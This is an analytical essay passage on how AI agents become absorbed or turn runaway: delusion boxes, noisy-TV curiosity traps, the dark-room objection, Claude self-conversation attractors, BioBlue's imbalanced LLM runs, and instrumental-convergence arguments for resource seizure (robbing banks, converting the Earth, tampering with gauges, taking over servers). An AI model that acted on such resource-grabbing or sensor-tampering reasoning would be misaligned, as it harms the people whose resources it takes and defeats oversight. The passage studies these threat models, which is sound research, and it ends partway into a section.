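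Hibbard's reply therefore works if a designer can tie the utility function to the right part of an accurate model, which is now the main difficulty. He offers examples instead of a general proof, and accepts that the designer's description of the goal may match nothing in the model that the agent learns. In that case, he writes, the agent fails or keeps searching for a match. This search may never end, so it could become absorbing too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed adding delusion boxes to ordinary training environments, which would let researchers test such designs in practice.

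### Curiosity and the noisy TV

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it can't learn about the environment from its own program. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), adds the condition that the box can't generate truly random observations. A box with a source of real noise would provide endless observations that the agent can't predict. Researchers who build curious agents call a version of this the noisy-TV problem.

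Designers add curiosity when the reward for the real task is rare. An agent that earns a point only at the end of a maze may never reach the end by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, gave agents an extra reward for being surprised:

*reward* = −log *p*(what the agent sees next | what it sees now, its action)

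Here *p* is the probability that the agent's predictive model assigned to what happened. In practice, the images were compressed into shorter descriptions, and the reward was the squared error of the prediction. As the agent learns an area, its predictions there improve and the reward falls, which pushes it towards places it hasn't seen.

This worked well in most video games. Agents rewarded only for curiosity outscored random play in at least 70% of 48 Atari games. Burda and colleagues then built a nine-room maze in which the agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned 1 point for reaching it. Agents that received only this point never found the goal, while those also rewarded for curiosity typically learned to reach it every time.

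The researchers next put a television in the maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently when the experiment ran long enough. The published curves average three runs, so the slowdown is better supported than its exact size. They had to build this test because they hadn't seen the problem in their games.

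Suppose the television has eight equally likely channels. Even the best possible model gives each a probability of 1/8, so the agent gets a reward of 3 bits for surprise (−log₂ 1/8) every time it changes the channel, however often it has done so before. A new corridor might give 6 bits at first, but that reward falls towards zero as the agent learns what is there. Once the accessible rooms give less than 3 bits a step, the agent gets more reward from the television. It is still observing, but what it sees on the screen doesn't help it decide what to do next.

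A small weight on curiosity doesn't necessarily prevent this, because curiosity is the only reward an agent has until it finds its first real one. This holds even at the weights Burda and colleagues used in a separate test on Atari games with rare rewards, which were 0.01 for curiosity and 1 for the game's own reward. They also note that a poor learning algorithm or hidden information can make something that isn't random just as unpredictable to the agent.

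One repair is to estimate how much of the surprise is noise that learning cannot remove, and discount it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested this in video games that included an action for displaying random pictures. The method did far better than ordinary pixel-based curiosity when the pictures were available, and about as well when they were not. Two rival methods explored better without the distraction but remained vulnerable to it. One of them, random network distillation, rewards errors in predicting how a fixed, random network responds to each image. The reward shrinks for images the agent has seen many times, but a large enough supply of different images can still trap the agent.

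*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) instead rewards an agent for learning progress, meaning improvement in its predictions. Jürgen Schmidhuber was working on related ideas in 1991. An agent rewarded for learning progress gains nothing from the eight-channel television, because changing the channel produces 3 bits of surprise both before and after the agent has studied it. The 2025 paper still describes reliable exploration near noisy televisions as an open problem.

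Even if these repairs worked perfectly, they would only stop an agent from being attracted to noise. The agent could still watch a television indefinitely if it showed an endless supply of solvable but useless puzzles, because the agent would keep making real learning progress.

### The dark room

An agent that tries to avoid surprise seems to have an easier way to withdraw. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds, roughly, that living things perceive and act to keep the surprise of their sensory input low. Critics asked why animals don't then find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who repeats the objection and concludes that perception and action must be for more than reducing surprise. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent does much the same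 as an animal staying in the dark room when it uses the box to send itself a predictable sequence.

The cognitive scientist Chris Thornton had earlier put several puzzles to Friston, who replied in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved* (2010) that prior beliefs settle what ambiguous input means. In 2012 the two of them and the philosopher Andy Clark published an answer to the dark-room problem that also relies on prior beliefs. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* expresses this answer by distinguishing two quantities. *H*[*S*] is the average unpredictability of the agent's sensory states *S*, which is close to zero in a dark room. *H*[*S*|*m*] is surprise relative to the agent's own model, *m*. The theory concerns the second quantity, and most animals' models don't predict a life in the dark.

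Suppose an animal's model gives light a 95% probability at any moment and darkness 5%. Each moment of darkness carries about 4.3 bits of surprise, and each moment of light about 0.07. Constant darkness would therefore keep surprising the animal, even though an outside observer could predict it perfectly.

Surprise drives an animal out of a dark room only if the animal's expectations stay the same. An animal that updated its expectations after a week in the dark would find the dark less surprising and might have no reason to leave. Friston and his co-authors therefore need some expectations that experience doesn't overwrite, such as an inherited aversion to dehydration. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* includes these as prior preferences, and notes that a human doesn't expect to be in a dark room for long, although a bat might.

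This answer overcomes the objection, but it makes the agent's behaviour depend mostly on its prior preferences. No one can predict whether a surprise-minimising agent will leave the room without knowing what it expects. Evolution supplied those expectations in animals, but the designer of an artificial agent would have to choose them.

Avoiding the dark room also doesn't guarantee contact with the world. In these accounts, agents act to obtain the sensory evidence they expect. An agent that expects light could walk outside, or it could set a delusion box to show it a sunny garden. To rule out the box, the agent's preferences would have to be about the garden itself, which brings back Hibbard's problem of tying a goal to the right part of a model.

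### Language models in conversation with themselves

When two copies of a language model talk to each other, they sometimes settle into narrow, repetitive exchanges. Anthropic reported this about its Claude models in May 2025. According to Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025), the company found that pairs of Claude models gravitated towards what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, in which they talked about gratitude and unity and wrote rows of spiral symbols. A transcript in *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* ends with little more than stage directions for silence and stillness. *The bliss attractor*, a forum post about Anthropic's report, says that 90–100% of conversations settled into such uniform phases.

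Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, covers more models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a digest of its results, describes 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long and begun with an instruction that left the models free to do as they liked. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Claude Opus 4 (about 35%). Claude Opus 4.6 most often discussed performativity (about 46%), and Claude Haiku 4.5 the conversation itself (about 50%). The 35% for Opus 4 is far below the earlier 90–100%, but the two figures may measure different things, since a conversation mostly about something else can still end in blissful silence. The differences between models suggest that what the models turn to in these conversations depends on how developers trained them.

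Scott Alexander's explanation in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* requires no goal. He compares the conversations to repeatedly asking an image generator to copy its own output, which turns a slight bias into a caricature. If a model has a slight tendency towards spiritual language, each copy picks it up from the other and adds a little more. For example, if every turn increased the share of such language by a tenth, 1% would become about 17% after 30 turns. Another post, *The bliss attractor as entropy minimum*, conjectures that the text becomes steadily more predictable as the conversation goes on. That would make the conversation resemble a dark room, but accumulated bias could explain the growing predictability just as well as a preference for predictable input.

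The agents in Ring and Orseau's argument choose the box because they expect a higher score from it. Anthropic's reports do not establish that the Claude models steered towards these states for a similar reason. A model that describes a state as joyful may only be continuing the style of the conversation, and Anthropic avoided claiming that its models had spiritual experiences.

The conversations also couldn't show neglect, because the models had no task and no surroundings apart from each other. The turn limit ended each of the 2026 conversations, so they don't meet the test of having no inner stop. The two chatting agents in *Agents of Chaos* had no such limit, and they began designing a coordination protocol instead of falling silent. A more informative experiment would give two models a job, let them talk until they began to repeat themselves, and then send a message that required action.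 If they responded less often than pairs sent the same message early on, that would be evidence that the conversation had drawn them away from their environment.

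## When one objective drives out the others

Giving an agent a second objective can limit the resources it spends on the first. An agent that must both prove theorems and watch a server, for example, has a reason to leave the theorems now and then. How strong that reason is depends on how the designer combines the two objectives into one score. The simplest method, a weighted sum, often favours putting all the agent's resources into one objective.

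### Why a weighted sum goes to extremes

Researchers call the rule for combining objectives a scalarisation function. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines the linear version as a weighted sum:

*score* = *w*₁*J*₁ + *w*₂*J*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*J*ₖ

Each *J* measures how much the agent achieves on one objective, and each *w* is a fixed weight. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that training an agent on this score is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward. A large enough gain on one objective therefore makes up for any loss on another.

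The agent in the earlier example splits 100 units of computation an hour between a proof and a server's alarms. If the designer values each unit spent on the proof at 3 and each unit spent on the alarms at 2, moving a unit from the alarms to the proof always adds 1 to the score, so the best split gives all 100 units to the proof. With equal weights, every split would score the same, and the agent would have no reason to stay near an even one.

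A concave utility function changes this because each further unit adds less than the one before. One example uses logarithms, where *x* is the computation for the proof and *y* the computation for the alarms:

*score* = 3 ln *x* + 2 ln *y*

An extra unit is now worth about 3/*x* on the proof and 2/*y* on the alarms. The best split makes these equal, which happens at 60/40.

| Units on the proof | Units on the alarms | Linear score | Logarithmic score |
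|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 240 | 19.3 |
| 60 | 40 | 260 | 19.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 290 | 18.1 |
| 99 | 1 | 299 | 13.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 300 | Minus infinity |

A weighted sum doesn't always lead to an extreme. If checking the alarms more than ten times an hour catches almost nothing new, a weighted sum of the benefits could favour a balance between checking and other tasks. The problem arises when the designer scores each additional check as if it were worth as much as the first.

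Linear weights can also rule out a compromise. Suppose an agent must choose once between three plans, which achieve 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 4 and 4 on two objectives. With any weights that sum to 1, one of the lopsided plans scores at least 5, while the compromise scores 4. Adding the square roots of the two values instead gives the compromise 4 and the others about 3.2. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives another example, in which linear weights miss some options that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative improves one objective without worsening another. This applies to agents that don't randomise, since one that could toss a coin between the lopsided plans would average 5 on each objective and wouldn't need the compromise.

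### Diminishing returns and targets

In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) uses a distinction from economics to explain when adding objectives together is appropriate. Adding works for perfect substitutes, where more of one good fully replaces the other, but not for complements such as left and right shoes, since a pile of right shoes is nearly worthless to someone with a single left one. Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns for open-ended objectives, such as collecting gold and silver, and homeostatic goals for needs with a natural limit, such as food and water.

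A homeostatic goal is to keep a quantity near a target, so too much is as bad as too little. A simple version penalises the squared distance from each target *x*\*:

*score* = −*w*₁(*x*₁ − *x*₁\*)² − *w*₂(*x*₂ − *x*₂\*)²

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) describes a reinforcement learning setup in which the agent's reward is the reduction in its deviation from target levels. Suppose the targets for food and water are both 100, with equal weights, and food is at 90 and water at 98. One unit of food cuts the squared deviation by 19 (from 100 to 81), while one unit of water cuts it by 3 (from 4 to 1), so the agent should eat first. Once both levels reach 100, consuming more of either brings a negative reward.

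This form helps prevent absorption in two ways. It includes a state in which the best action is to do nothing, and if the levels change on their own, it gives the agent a reason to keep observing them. A logarithmic score for proving theorems has neither feature, since one more theorem always raises the score.

Curved scores are harder to train on. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the Bellman equations, which let an agent work out the value of a long plan one step at a time, don't carry over easily when the scalarisation is non-linear. If the score uses a logarithm, the value of a harvest depends on how much the agent has already collected. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that earlier methods of one common type needed far more data than ordinary reinforcement learning, and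 proves that an improved method can match the ordinary rate. The extra difficulty may help explain why designers often choose a weighted sum, but it is no longer a strong reason to choose one.

### The BioBlue experiments

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can keep objectives in balance over a long run. They placed two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four text environments, with 100 steps per run and ten runs for each model. At every step, the model read the current amounts, replied with whole numbers for how much to consume or harvest, and received its rewards as text. The instructions explained the rules, and the rewards followed the curves described above.

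| Environment | The model's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Harvest potatoes that regrow more slowly when fewer remain | Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much; GPT-4o mini took too little and cycled needlessly between amounts |
| One homeostatic objective | Keep one level near its target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two homeostatic objectives | Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both models pushed one level far above its target in some runs |
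| Two open-ended objectives | Split up to 10 units a step, with diminishing rewards for each objective | Both models put everything into one objective in some runs |

The failures with two objectives often followed a good start. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their targets for about 40 steps, then began adding to objective B when it was already above target, and B ended 227 too high. Some runs stayed near the targets to the end, but Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models usually didn't recover once they began to fail.

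In the most extreme published run, GPT-4o mini started overfeeding B at step 8. From step 31 it also raised the amount by 5 each time, from 15 to 325 by step 99. B finished 10,978 above its target of 100.

Objective A finished that run only 3 above its target. In every step that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print after the overfeeding began, the model topped up A if A had just been below target, and otherwise fed B. It was therefore still responding correctly to A's level, but B's level no longer affected what it did. An agent can stop responding to one part of its environment while still responding to another, so a test that averages over all its observations could miss the failure.

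B grew without taking anything from A because the supply was unlimited. The environment with two open-ended objectives models crowding out better, since every unit used for one objective is unavailable to the other.

### What the imbalance costs

In that environment, the totals started at 110 for A and 120 for B, and the reward grew with the base-1.01 logarithm of each total. A model that used its full allowance harvested 1,000 units in a run. The log rewards below are calculated from the paper's formulas, not reported by Pihlakas and Kuriakose, and they exclude a separate penalty for imbalance.

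| Run | Final totals (A and B) | Units harvested | Log reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect balance (calculated) | 615 and 615 | 1,000 | 337 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, told to balance | 659 and 571 | 1,000 | 337 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, not told | 1,076 and 154 | 1,000 | 254 |
| GPT-4o mini, told to balance | 125 and 1,105 | 1,000 | 236 |

All four runs would get the same score if scoring were linear. The logarithm separates them, but by less than the totals might suggest, since the lopsided run by Claude 3.5 Haiku still scores three quarters of the maximum. The waste is clearer in that run's last step, when the model added 10 units to A and gained about 0.9. Adding them to B would have gained about 6.3. The imbalance penalty for that step, again calculated from the formulas, was 460.

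The model reached this point gradually. At step 3 it harvested 4 units for A and 6 for B, then 5 and 5, then 6 and 4. This shift made sense at first because A was behind. The totals were almost level by step 7, at 149 and 151, but the model kept shifting units to A, and from step 11 it put all 10 into A every time.

GPT-4o mini made the opposite shift even though its instructions included a sentence about the benefit of balancing. It went from 5 and 5 to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and by step 6 it put everything into B, which had been ahead from the start. Pihlakas and colleagues say the added sentence improved performance notably but didn't prevent every failure.

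### Four possible explanations

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several hypotheses. The model may be imitating its own recent actions instead of following its instructions. When it is uncertain, it may fall back on a general assumption that more reward is better. Developers may have trained it on a linear sum of rewards, which would teach it that neglecting one objective is acceptable. Or a long, repetitive run may shift the model's internal state towards erratic behaviour. They compare this to boredom or fatigue, with a caution about the metaphor.

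Imitation fits the published numbers best. When amounts rise by exactly 5, or shares move by exactly one unit until they reach the limit, the model seems to be continuing a number sequence. In the extreme run, GPT-4o mini fed B 80 units, stopped for a step to top up A, and then resumed at 85. A general drive to maximise doesn't explain why the model kept A close to its target. Linear aggregation doesn't explain this either, at least on its own, because a model that valued both levels linearly and had unlimited food should have overfed both.

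The linear explanation also depends on a long chain of inference. Pihlakas and Kuriakose cite a 2022 paper on training an assistant, in which Yuntao Bai and colleagues combined helpfulness and harmlessness scores with linear weights. Even if later developers did the same, it is unclear why this would affect how a model divides a harvest.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by deleting the message history in the middle of a runaway run, leaving only the instructions and the current levels, which are all the model needs. If the model recovered, the history would be the cause, which would point to imitation or drift. If the runaway behaviour continued, a built-in tendency to maximise or to trade objectives off linearly would be more likely.

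To tell imitation from drift, researchers could give one fresh model a short, invented history of rising amounts and give another a long history of correct but monotonous control. Failure after the short history would point to imitation, and failure after the long one to drift. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest hiding the rewards and showing only the levels, which would test whether the reward signal itself prompts the model to maximise. Testing the linear explanation properly would require training otherwise identical models on linear and concave scores.

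The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* also favours imitation as the explanation, but does not explain why the runaway behaviour appears only with several objectives. A model with one level to control also had a history to imitate, yet it mostly succeeded over the same 100 steps. Two streams of numbers may make it harder for the model to connect each action with its effect. Researchers could test this by asking the model about each objective in a separate message.

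### How far the results reach

*BioBlue* shows that this failure can happen, but not how often. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose the printed excerpts to illustrate failures and report no aggregate scores. Pihlakas argues that averages would hide the pattern, since the models fail at different steps and sometimes favour A and sometimes B. That is a fair objection to averaging the totals, but the paper could still report how many of the ten runs failed this way, which readers currently have to count from the raw logs.

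The team did most of the work at a hackathon in early 2025, and the two models were small even then and are now well behind current systems. Nobody appears to have published a replication on models from 2026, so it is unknown whether newer ones still fail in this way. A program of a few lines could also solve all four environments, and an agent with a code tool might write one.

Two studies of related behaviour had different results. *SimulCost* (2026) had language models choose settings for physics simulations, where every attempt used more computation. Some models found a good enough solution but kept searching for the best one, despite explicit instructions that all attempts counted. The study also found models that stopped too soon because they treated a stable answer as the only sign of success. The results of *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) were more encouraging. Its models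 produced sensible control actions from a plain prompt, and several versions consistently used the equipment less when asked to. Neither study tested whether a model keeps two independent levels on target, so neither confirms nor refutes *BioBlue*.

### The utility monster

Pihlakas first called the runaway behaviour a "utility monster", after a thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a being that gets far more happiness from each unit of a resource than anyone else. If the right action is whichever produces the most total happiness, everyone should give the monster everything they have. After a reader of the online post objected that the term didn't fit the models' behaviour, Pihlakas renamed it "runaway optimiser". He still defends the comparison as a generalisation in which objectives compete inside one agent, as people do in Nozick's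 example.

The comparison to a utility monster works well when the score is a weighted sum. If each unit of computation adds 3 points when spent on the proof and 2 when spent on the alarms, the proof is a small utility monster, and the agent maximizes its score by spending all its computation on the proof.

The comparison with Nozick's monster fits the *BioBlue* runs less well. The monster gains more from each unit than anyone else would, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku's lopsided run, objective A was gaining about a seventh as much from each unit as B would have. The models also failed to follow a reasonable rule, while the thought experiment shows that a maximiser can follow a bad rule correctly.

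Nozick's example also shows that concave utility may not give every objective enough resources, although diminishing returns ensure that each gets some. An agent that maximizes a logarithmic score divides its resources in proportion to the weights, so weights of 99 and 1 would lead it to the 99/1 split that leaves an alarm unread for up to four hours. The designer still has to choose weights that give each objective what it needs.

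### Several objectives as a safeguard

*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas and the research collaboration Three Laws, 2025) argues more broadly for goals of this kind. Because each objective has a range that counts as good enough, less depends on any one of them and the agent has less reason to take extreme actions. Pihlakas also expects balancing objectives to reduce the damage from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. If one measure is faulty, an agent with diminishing returns gains less and less from exploiting it.

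In support, Pihlakas cites work by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that a single reward number isn't enough and that an agent's objectives should include safety. They had earlier proposed a thresholded lexicographic ordering, in which the agent first brings its safety objectives up to a set level and only then pursues performance. In the server example, the designer could require the agent to read every alarm within 12 minutes. This takes 20 units an hour, which the agent couldn't use for the proof even if it found a promising lemma.

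A strict threshold can create the problem it is meant to prevent. If the designer demanded a reading within two minutes, the agent would fail even with all 100 units, which allow a pass only every 2.4 minutes. It would then put all its units into the alarms and never work on the proof. Pihlakas prefers to treat most safety objectives as soft constraints, which the agent can trade off slightly but which matter much more as the deviation grows.

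Benjamin Smith, Robert Klassert and Pihlakas proposed another compromise in 2023, called soft maximin. A full maximin rule scores the agent only by its worst objective, so the agent can't make up for neglecting one objective by doing well on another. But the rule also makes the agent cautious, and an objective that can't be improved can dominate every decision. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) describes worst-case scoring as more conservative than rules that take several rewards into account at once.

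All these rules still produce a single ranking of outcomes, and the agent tries to reach the highest-ranked outcome it can. Having several objectives therefore offers no protection by itself. The protection comes from the shape of the score, and it covers only the objectives the designer listed. An agent that balances food, water and gold perfectly may still ignore a fire, or take resources from others to keep its own levels on target. It may also tamper with its gauges, as in a delusion box, if the score depends on the readings instead of the actual levels.

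The designer also has to choose a target, such as how many theorems an agent should prove or how much certainty it should seek. Nothing fixes these amounts the way an animal's body largely fixes how much food and water it needs. If the target is far too high, the agent will behave as if its goal were open-ended until it reaches the target.

The *BioBlue* runs show a more basic difficulty, which is that a language model may not act on a well-shaped score even when the score is described in the prompt and reported after every step. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that training on concave scores would make balance the model's best strategy, but they haven't tested this. A useful test would be to train a model on several unrelated tasks at once, with a shared budget and a score that rewards progress on all of them, and then check whether it still divides its effort sensibly on new tasks.

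## Why an unbounded goal takes resources from its surroundings

At worst, a theorem-proving agent with a fixed budget neglects its other duties. If it can also enlarge its budget, it has a reason to take resources that other people are using. The standard illustration is a machine asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. More hardware would speed up its search for a proof, so the machine turns the Earth into computers and kills everyone in the process.

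Writers usually credit the Riemann hypothesis example to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, gave an early written version in which the machine converts the whole solar system. In the glossary, he recalls first hearing it from Minsky in slightly different words. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* also credits Minsky, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) cite the textbook for it in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him. Minsky warned in print in 1984 that a small design mistake could lead powerful machines to put their goals ahead of ours, using examples from science fiction such as HAL. But the credit for the Riemann version comes from other people's reports of what he said.

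Yudkowsky described two ways the catastrophe could happen. First, the machine might fail to notice that converting the solar system would harm anyone. He thought this unlikely in a machine clever enough to do the conversion, and expected smaller mistakes of the same kind to appear in the laboratory first. Second, the designers might make the proof the machine's final goal when for them it was only instrumental. They want a proof so that someone can read it, and not badly enough to kill six billion people, but the machine is given the goal without that context.

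### The argument in five premises

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. His main example was a chess-playing robot. In a talk on the paper, published as a transcript in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that such a robot would try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because more of them helps with almost any goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes how a robot that wants computing power, as well as money for chess tutors, would have a motive to break into computers and rob banks. It would also want these resources early, so that it could use them for longer and keep rivals from getting them.

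In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and most people have good reasons to file a tax return without feeling an urge to do it.

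For resources, the argument needs five premises.

1. Endless goal: the agent can always advance its goal further.
2. Useful resources: more resources would help it do so.
3. Foresight: the agent recognises this and plans accordingly.
4. Low cost: it can get the resources for less than they are worth to it.
5. No competing value: nothing else the agent values outweighs the gain from taking them.

An agent that meets all five premises will take the resources. None of the premises requires hostility or a wish for power. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) presents the argument as almost a truism: if you want to play good chess and resources help you play better, you should try to get more resources. The dispute is therefore mostly about which real agents satisfy the premises.

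### Whether the goal calls for more

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has argued that only large-scale goals support the inference. An agent that has to book one flight by noon gains nothing from owning an airline, and most tasks people give agents are about this size. This seriously limits the endless-goal premise, because an agent can be extremely capable without having a large goal. Anyone applying the argument to a particular system has to show that the system is pursuing something large, such as a company's profits over many years, as well as that it is intelligent.

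Bostrom partly answers this by imagining a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. It would still have reasons to harvest resources from the rest of the universe, such as calculating better ways of running the planet and building stronger defences around it. This argument works if the agent pursues every small improvement and gathering the resources takes almost no effort. An agent that stops once the planet is safe enough would have no such reason, so Ngo's point still applies to agents with modest goals and a clear stopping point. The Riemann machine is harder to classify because a proof would complete its task, but it can always use more hardware until it finds one.

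The useful-resources premise also has exceptions. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advice may likewise have little use for more intelligence of its own. Yudkowsky made the general point that a means being useful for most goals gives an agent no extra reason to pursue it. An agent that wants to shut itself down has no reason to prolong its life, and one that wants an untouched forest has no reason to build a sawmill.

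Bostrom replies that such exceptions become rarer as technology improves. With mature technology, an agent could turn basic matter and energy into whatever its goal required, such as computers, defences or paperclips. But the premise then depends on technology that no present agent has. For today's agents, the more plausible resources are computation, money and access to other systems, which are already useful for many tasks.

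### Whether the agent would find and afford the resources

A chess program that searches only through chess moves will never rob a bank, because robbery isn't among its options. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) uses this kind of limit to dispute Omohundro's conclusion. The paper questions whether a completely general search space makes sense, and gives the example of a military drone that can identify and kill combatants. If somebody taught the drone chess, nobody should be surprised if it killed its opponent, but the killing would follow from the options its designers gave it, not from a universal drive.

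This objection works well for narrow programs but is much weaker for an LLM agent with a command line and an internet connection. The agent's designers never list its possible actions, which include nearly anything a person could do with a computer. The objection's drone example also supports the main point, because in it a harmless goal leads to harm as soon as harmful actions become available.

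An agent may not find or act on every option it has. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to become consistent planners because inconsistent ones lose resources for nothing. In his example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in circles. Bostrom is less sure that the pressure to become consistent is strong. An agent that never meets anyone who exploits its inconsistencies may lose little by keeping them, and it saves the effort of removing them. Researchers therefore have to measure how consistently a trained agent plans.

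The premise that an agent gives up little by taking more resources affects the outcome more than it might seem to. Suppose an agent values a proof at 1, and each machine it takes has an independent 50% chance of finding the proof within a year. The first machine adds 0.5 to the expected value, the second adds 0.25, and the tenth adds about 0.001. The agent should stop when it would give up more to take another machine than the machine would add. Now suppose a different agent gains 1 from its first machine, 1/2 from its second, 1/3 from its third, and so on, which is roughly how a logarithmic score grows.

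| Cost of each machine | Machines worth taking if each gain is half the last | Machines worth taking if the *n*th adds 1/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 13 | 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 19 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

Making machines ten thousand times cheaper only about triples the number the agent takes if the gains from additional machines shrink quickly, but multiplies it by ten thousand if they shrink slowly. The agent takes machines without limit in both cases only if the cost is exactly zero. Yudkowsky described this situation when he wrote that converting the last of the solar system might add very little to the goal, but would still be desirable to an agent that placed no value on how things already were.

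Bostrom expects the resources needed for expansion to fall towards zero in the long run. An agent could settle much of the observable universe by launching a single probe that copies itself. He concludes that giving less weight to the distant future wouldn't stop the expansion. An agent that places almost no value on the resources a probe will collect in a hundred million years also places almost no value on the resources needed to launch a probe at that date.

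Bostrom attaches several conditions to this. Acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to gather them or the technology to use them, or that have rivals of similar power. An agent that starts late may find everything already taken. These conditions describe all present AI systems. An LLM agent that takes over a server, for example, risks being discovered and shut down.

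Two other critics, Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, argued that trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent trades only while trading gains it more than force would, so Waser's argument holds while machines are not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Frank Tipler thought resources were so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that plentiful resources elsewhere don't make the Earth's worthless. An agent could take both, unless taking the Earth's as well would use up more than it gained.

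The reply to Tipler estimates that sunlight supplies on the order of 10 million joules per square metre of land each day, while living matter stores on the order of 100 million. Burning all the vegetation would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days of sunshine, so an agent looking for energy would want the land more than the forest on it. Taking either would be bad for the inhabitants. But the reply assumes that the agent can pursue every source at once. An agent that could manage only a few projects would start with the best sites, which might not include the Earth.

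### Whether anything else it values would stop it

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that a highly capable mind would keep a goal such as computing the digits of pi. Bostrom answers with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. He thinks it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about pi than one that cares about human welfare.

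These positions only partly conflict, because orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible and Goertzel doubts that such a mind is likely. Bostrom notes that a combination of intelligence and goal can be possible without being easy to build. A mind trained on human writing and feedback may well care about many things besides its assigned task. But an agent that plans to reach a goal has a reason to keep that goal, so Goertzel needs to explain what would lead it to give up computing pi.

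The argument also applies to goals less strange than pi. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite an example in which an AI system directed to cure cancer kidnaps people to experiment on, or spreads robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. Its goal is admirable, but its designers left out other things that matter. An agent with several values could also take resources if it gave too little weight to the people using them. A mathematical model can help determine how much weight would be enough.

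### A model of regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions. Each region *i* has a state *sᵢ*, and at every step the agent chooses an action *aᵢ* in each region, which determines its next state:

*next sᵢ* = *Tᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *sᵢ*)

The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action can use resources up or produce new ones. "Resource" has a broad meaning here, so it could include a machine or a technique that makes new actions possible. Once the agent stops, it adds up the value of the final states:

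*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

An agent with an unbounded goal chooses whichever feasible plan gives the highest total value. An agent is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally. For example, an agent that values only proving theorems is indifferent to a hospital.

The proof uses what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a series of actions in one region that returns any resources it borrows and at some point yields extra ones. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. Suppose the agent has a plan that takes nothing from the hospital's region, and a cheap lunch is available there using resources that the plan leaves free. The agent can add the cheap lunch without disturbing the rest of its plan, and its total utility can't fall, because it doesn't care what happens to the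 hospital. At least one of its best plans therefore takes something from the region.

This shows only that the agent might take the hospital's resources. It will certainly take some if they make possible a better result elsewhere than it could achieve without them, because every plan that spares the region is then worse than one that doesn't. The result also covers an agent that cares about the region a little. Let Δ be the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's total. The agent will still take from the region if

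*value elsewhere with the region's resources* > *best value elsewhere without them* + Δ

### An example with two regions

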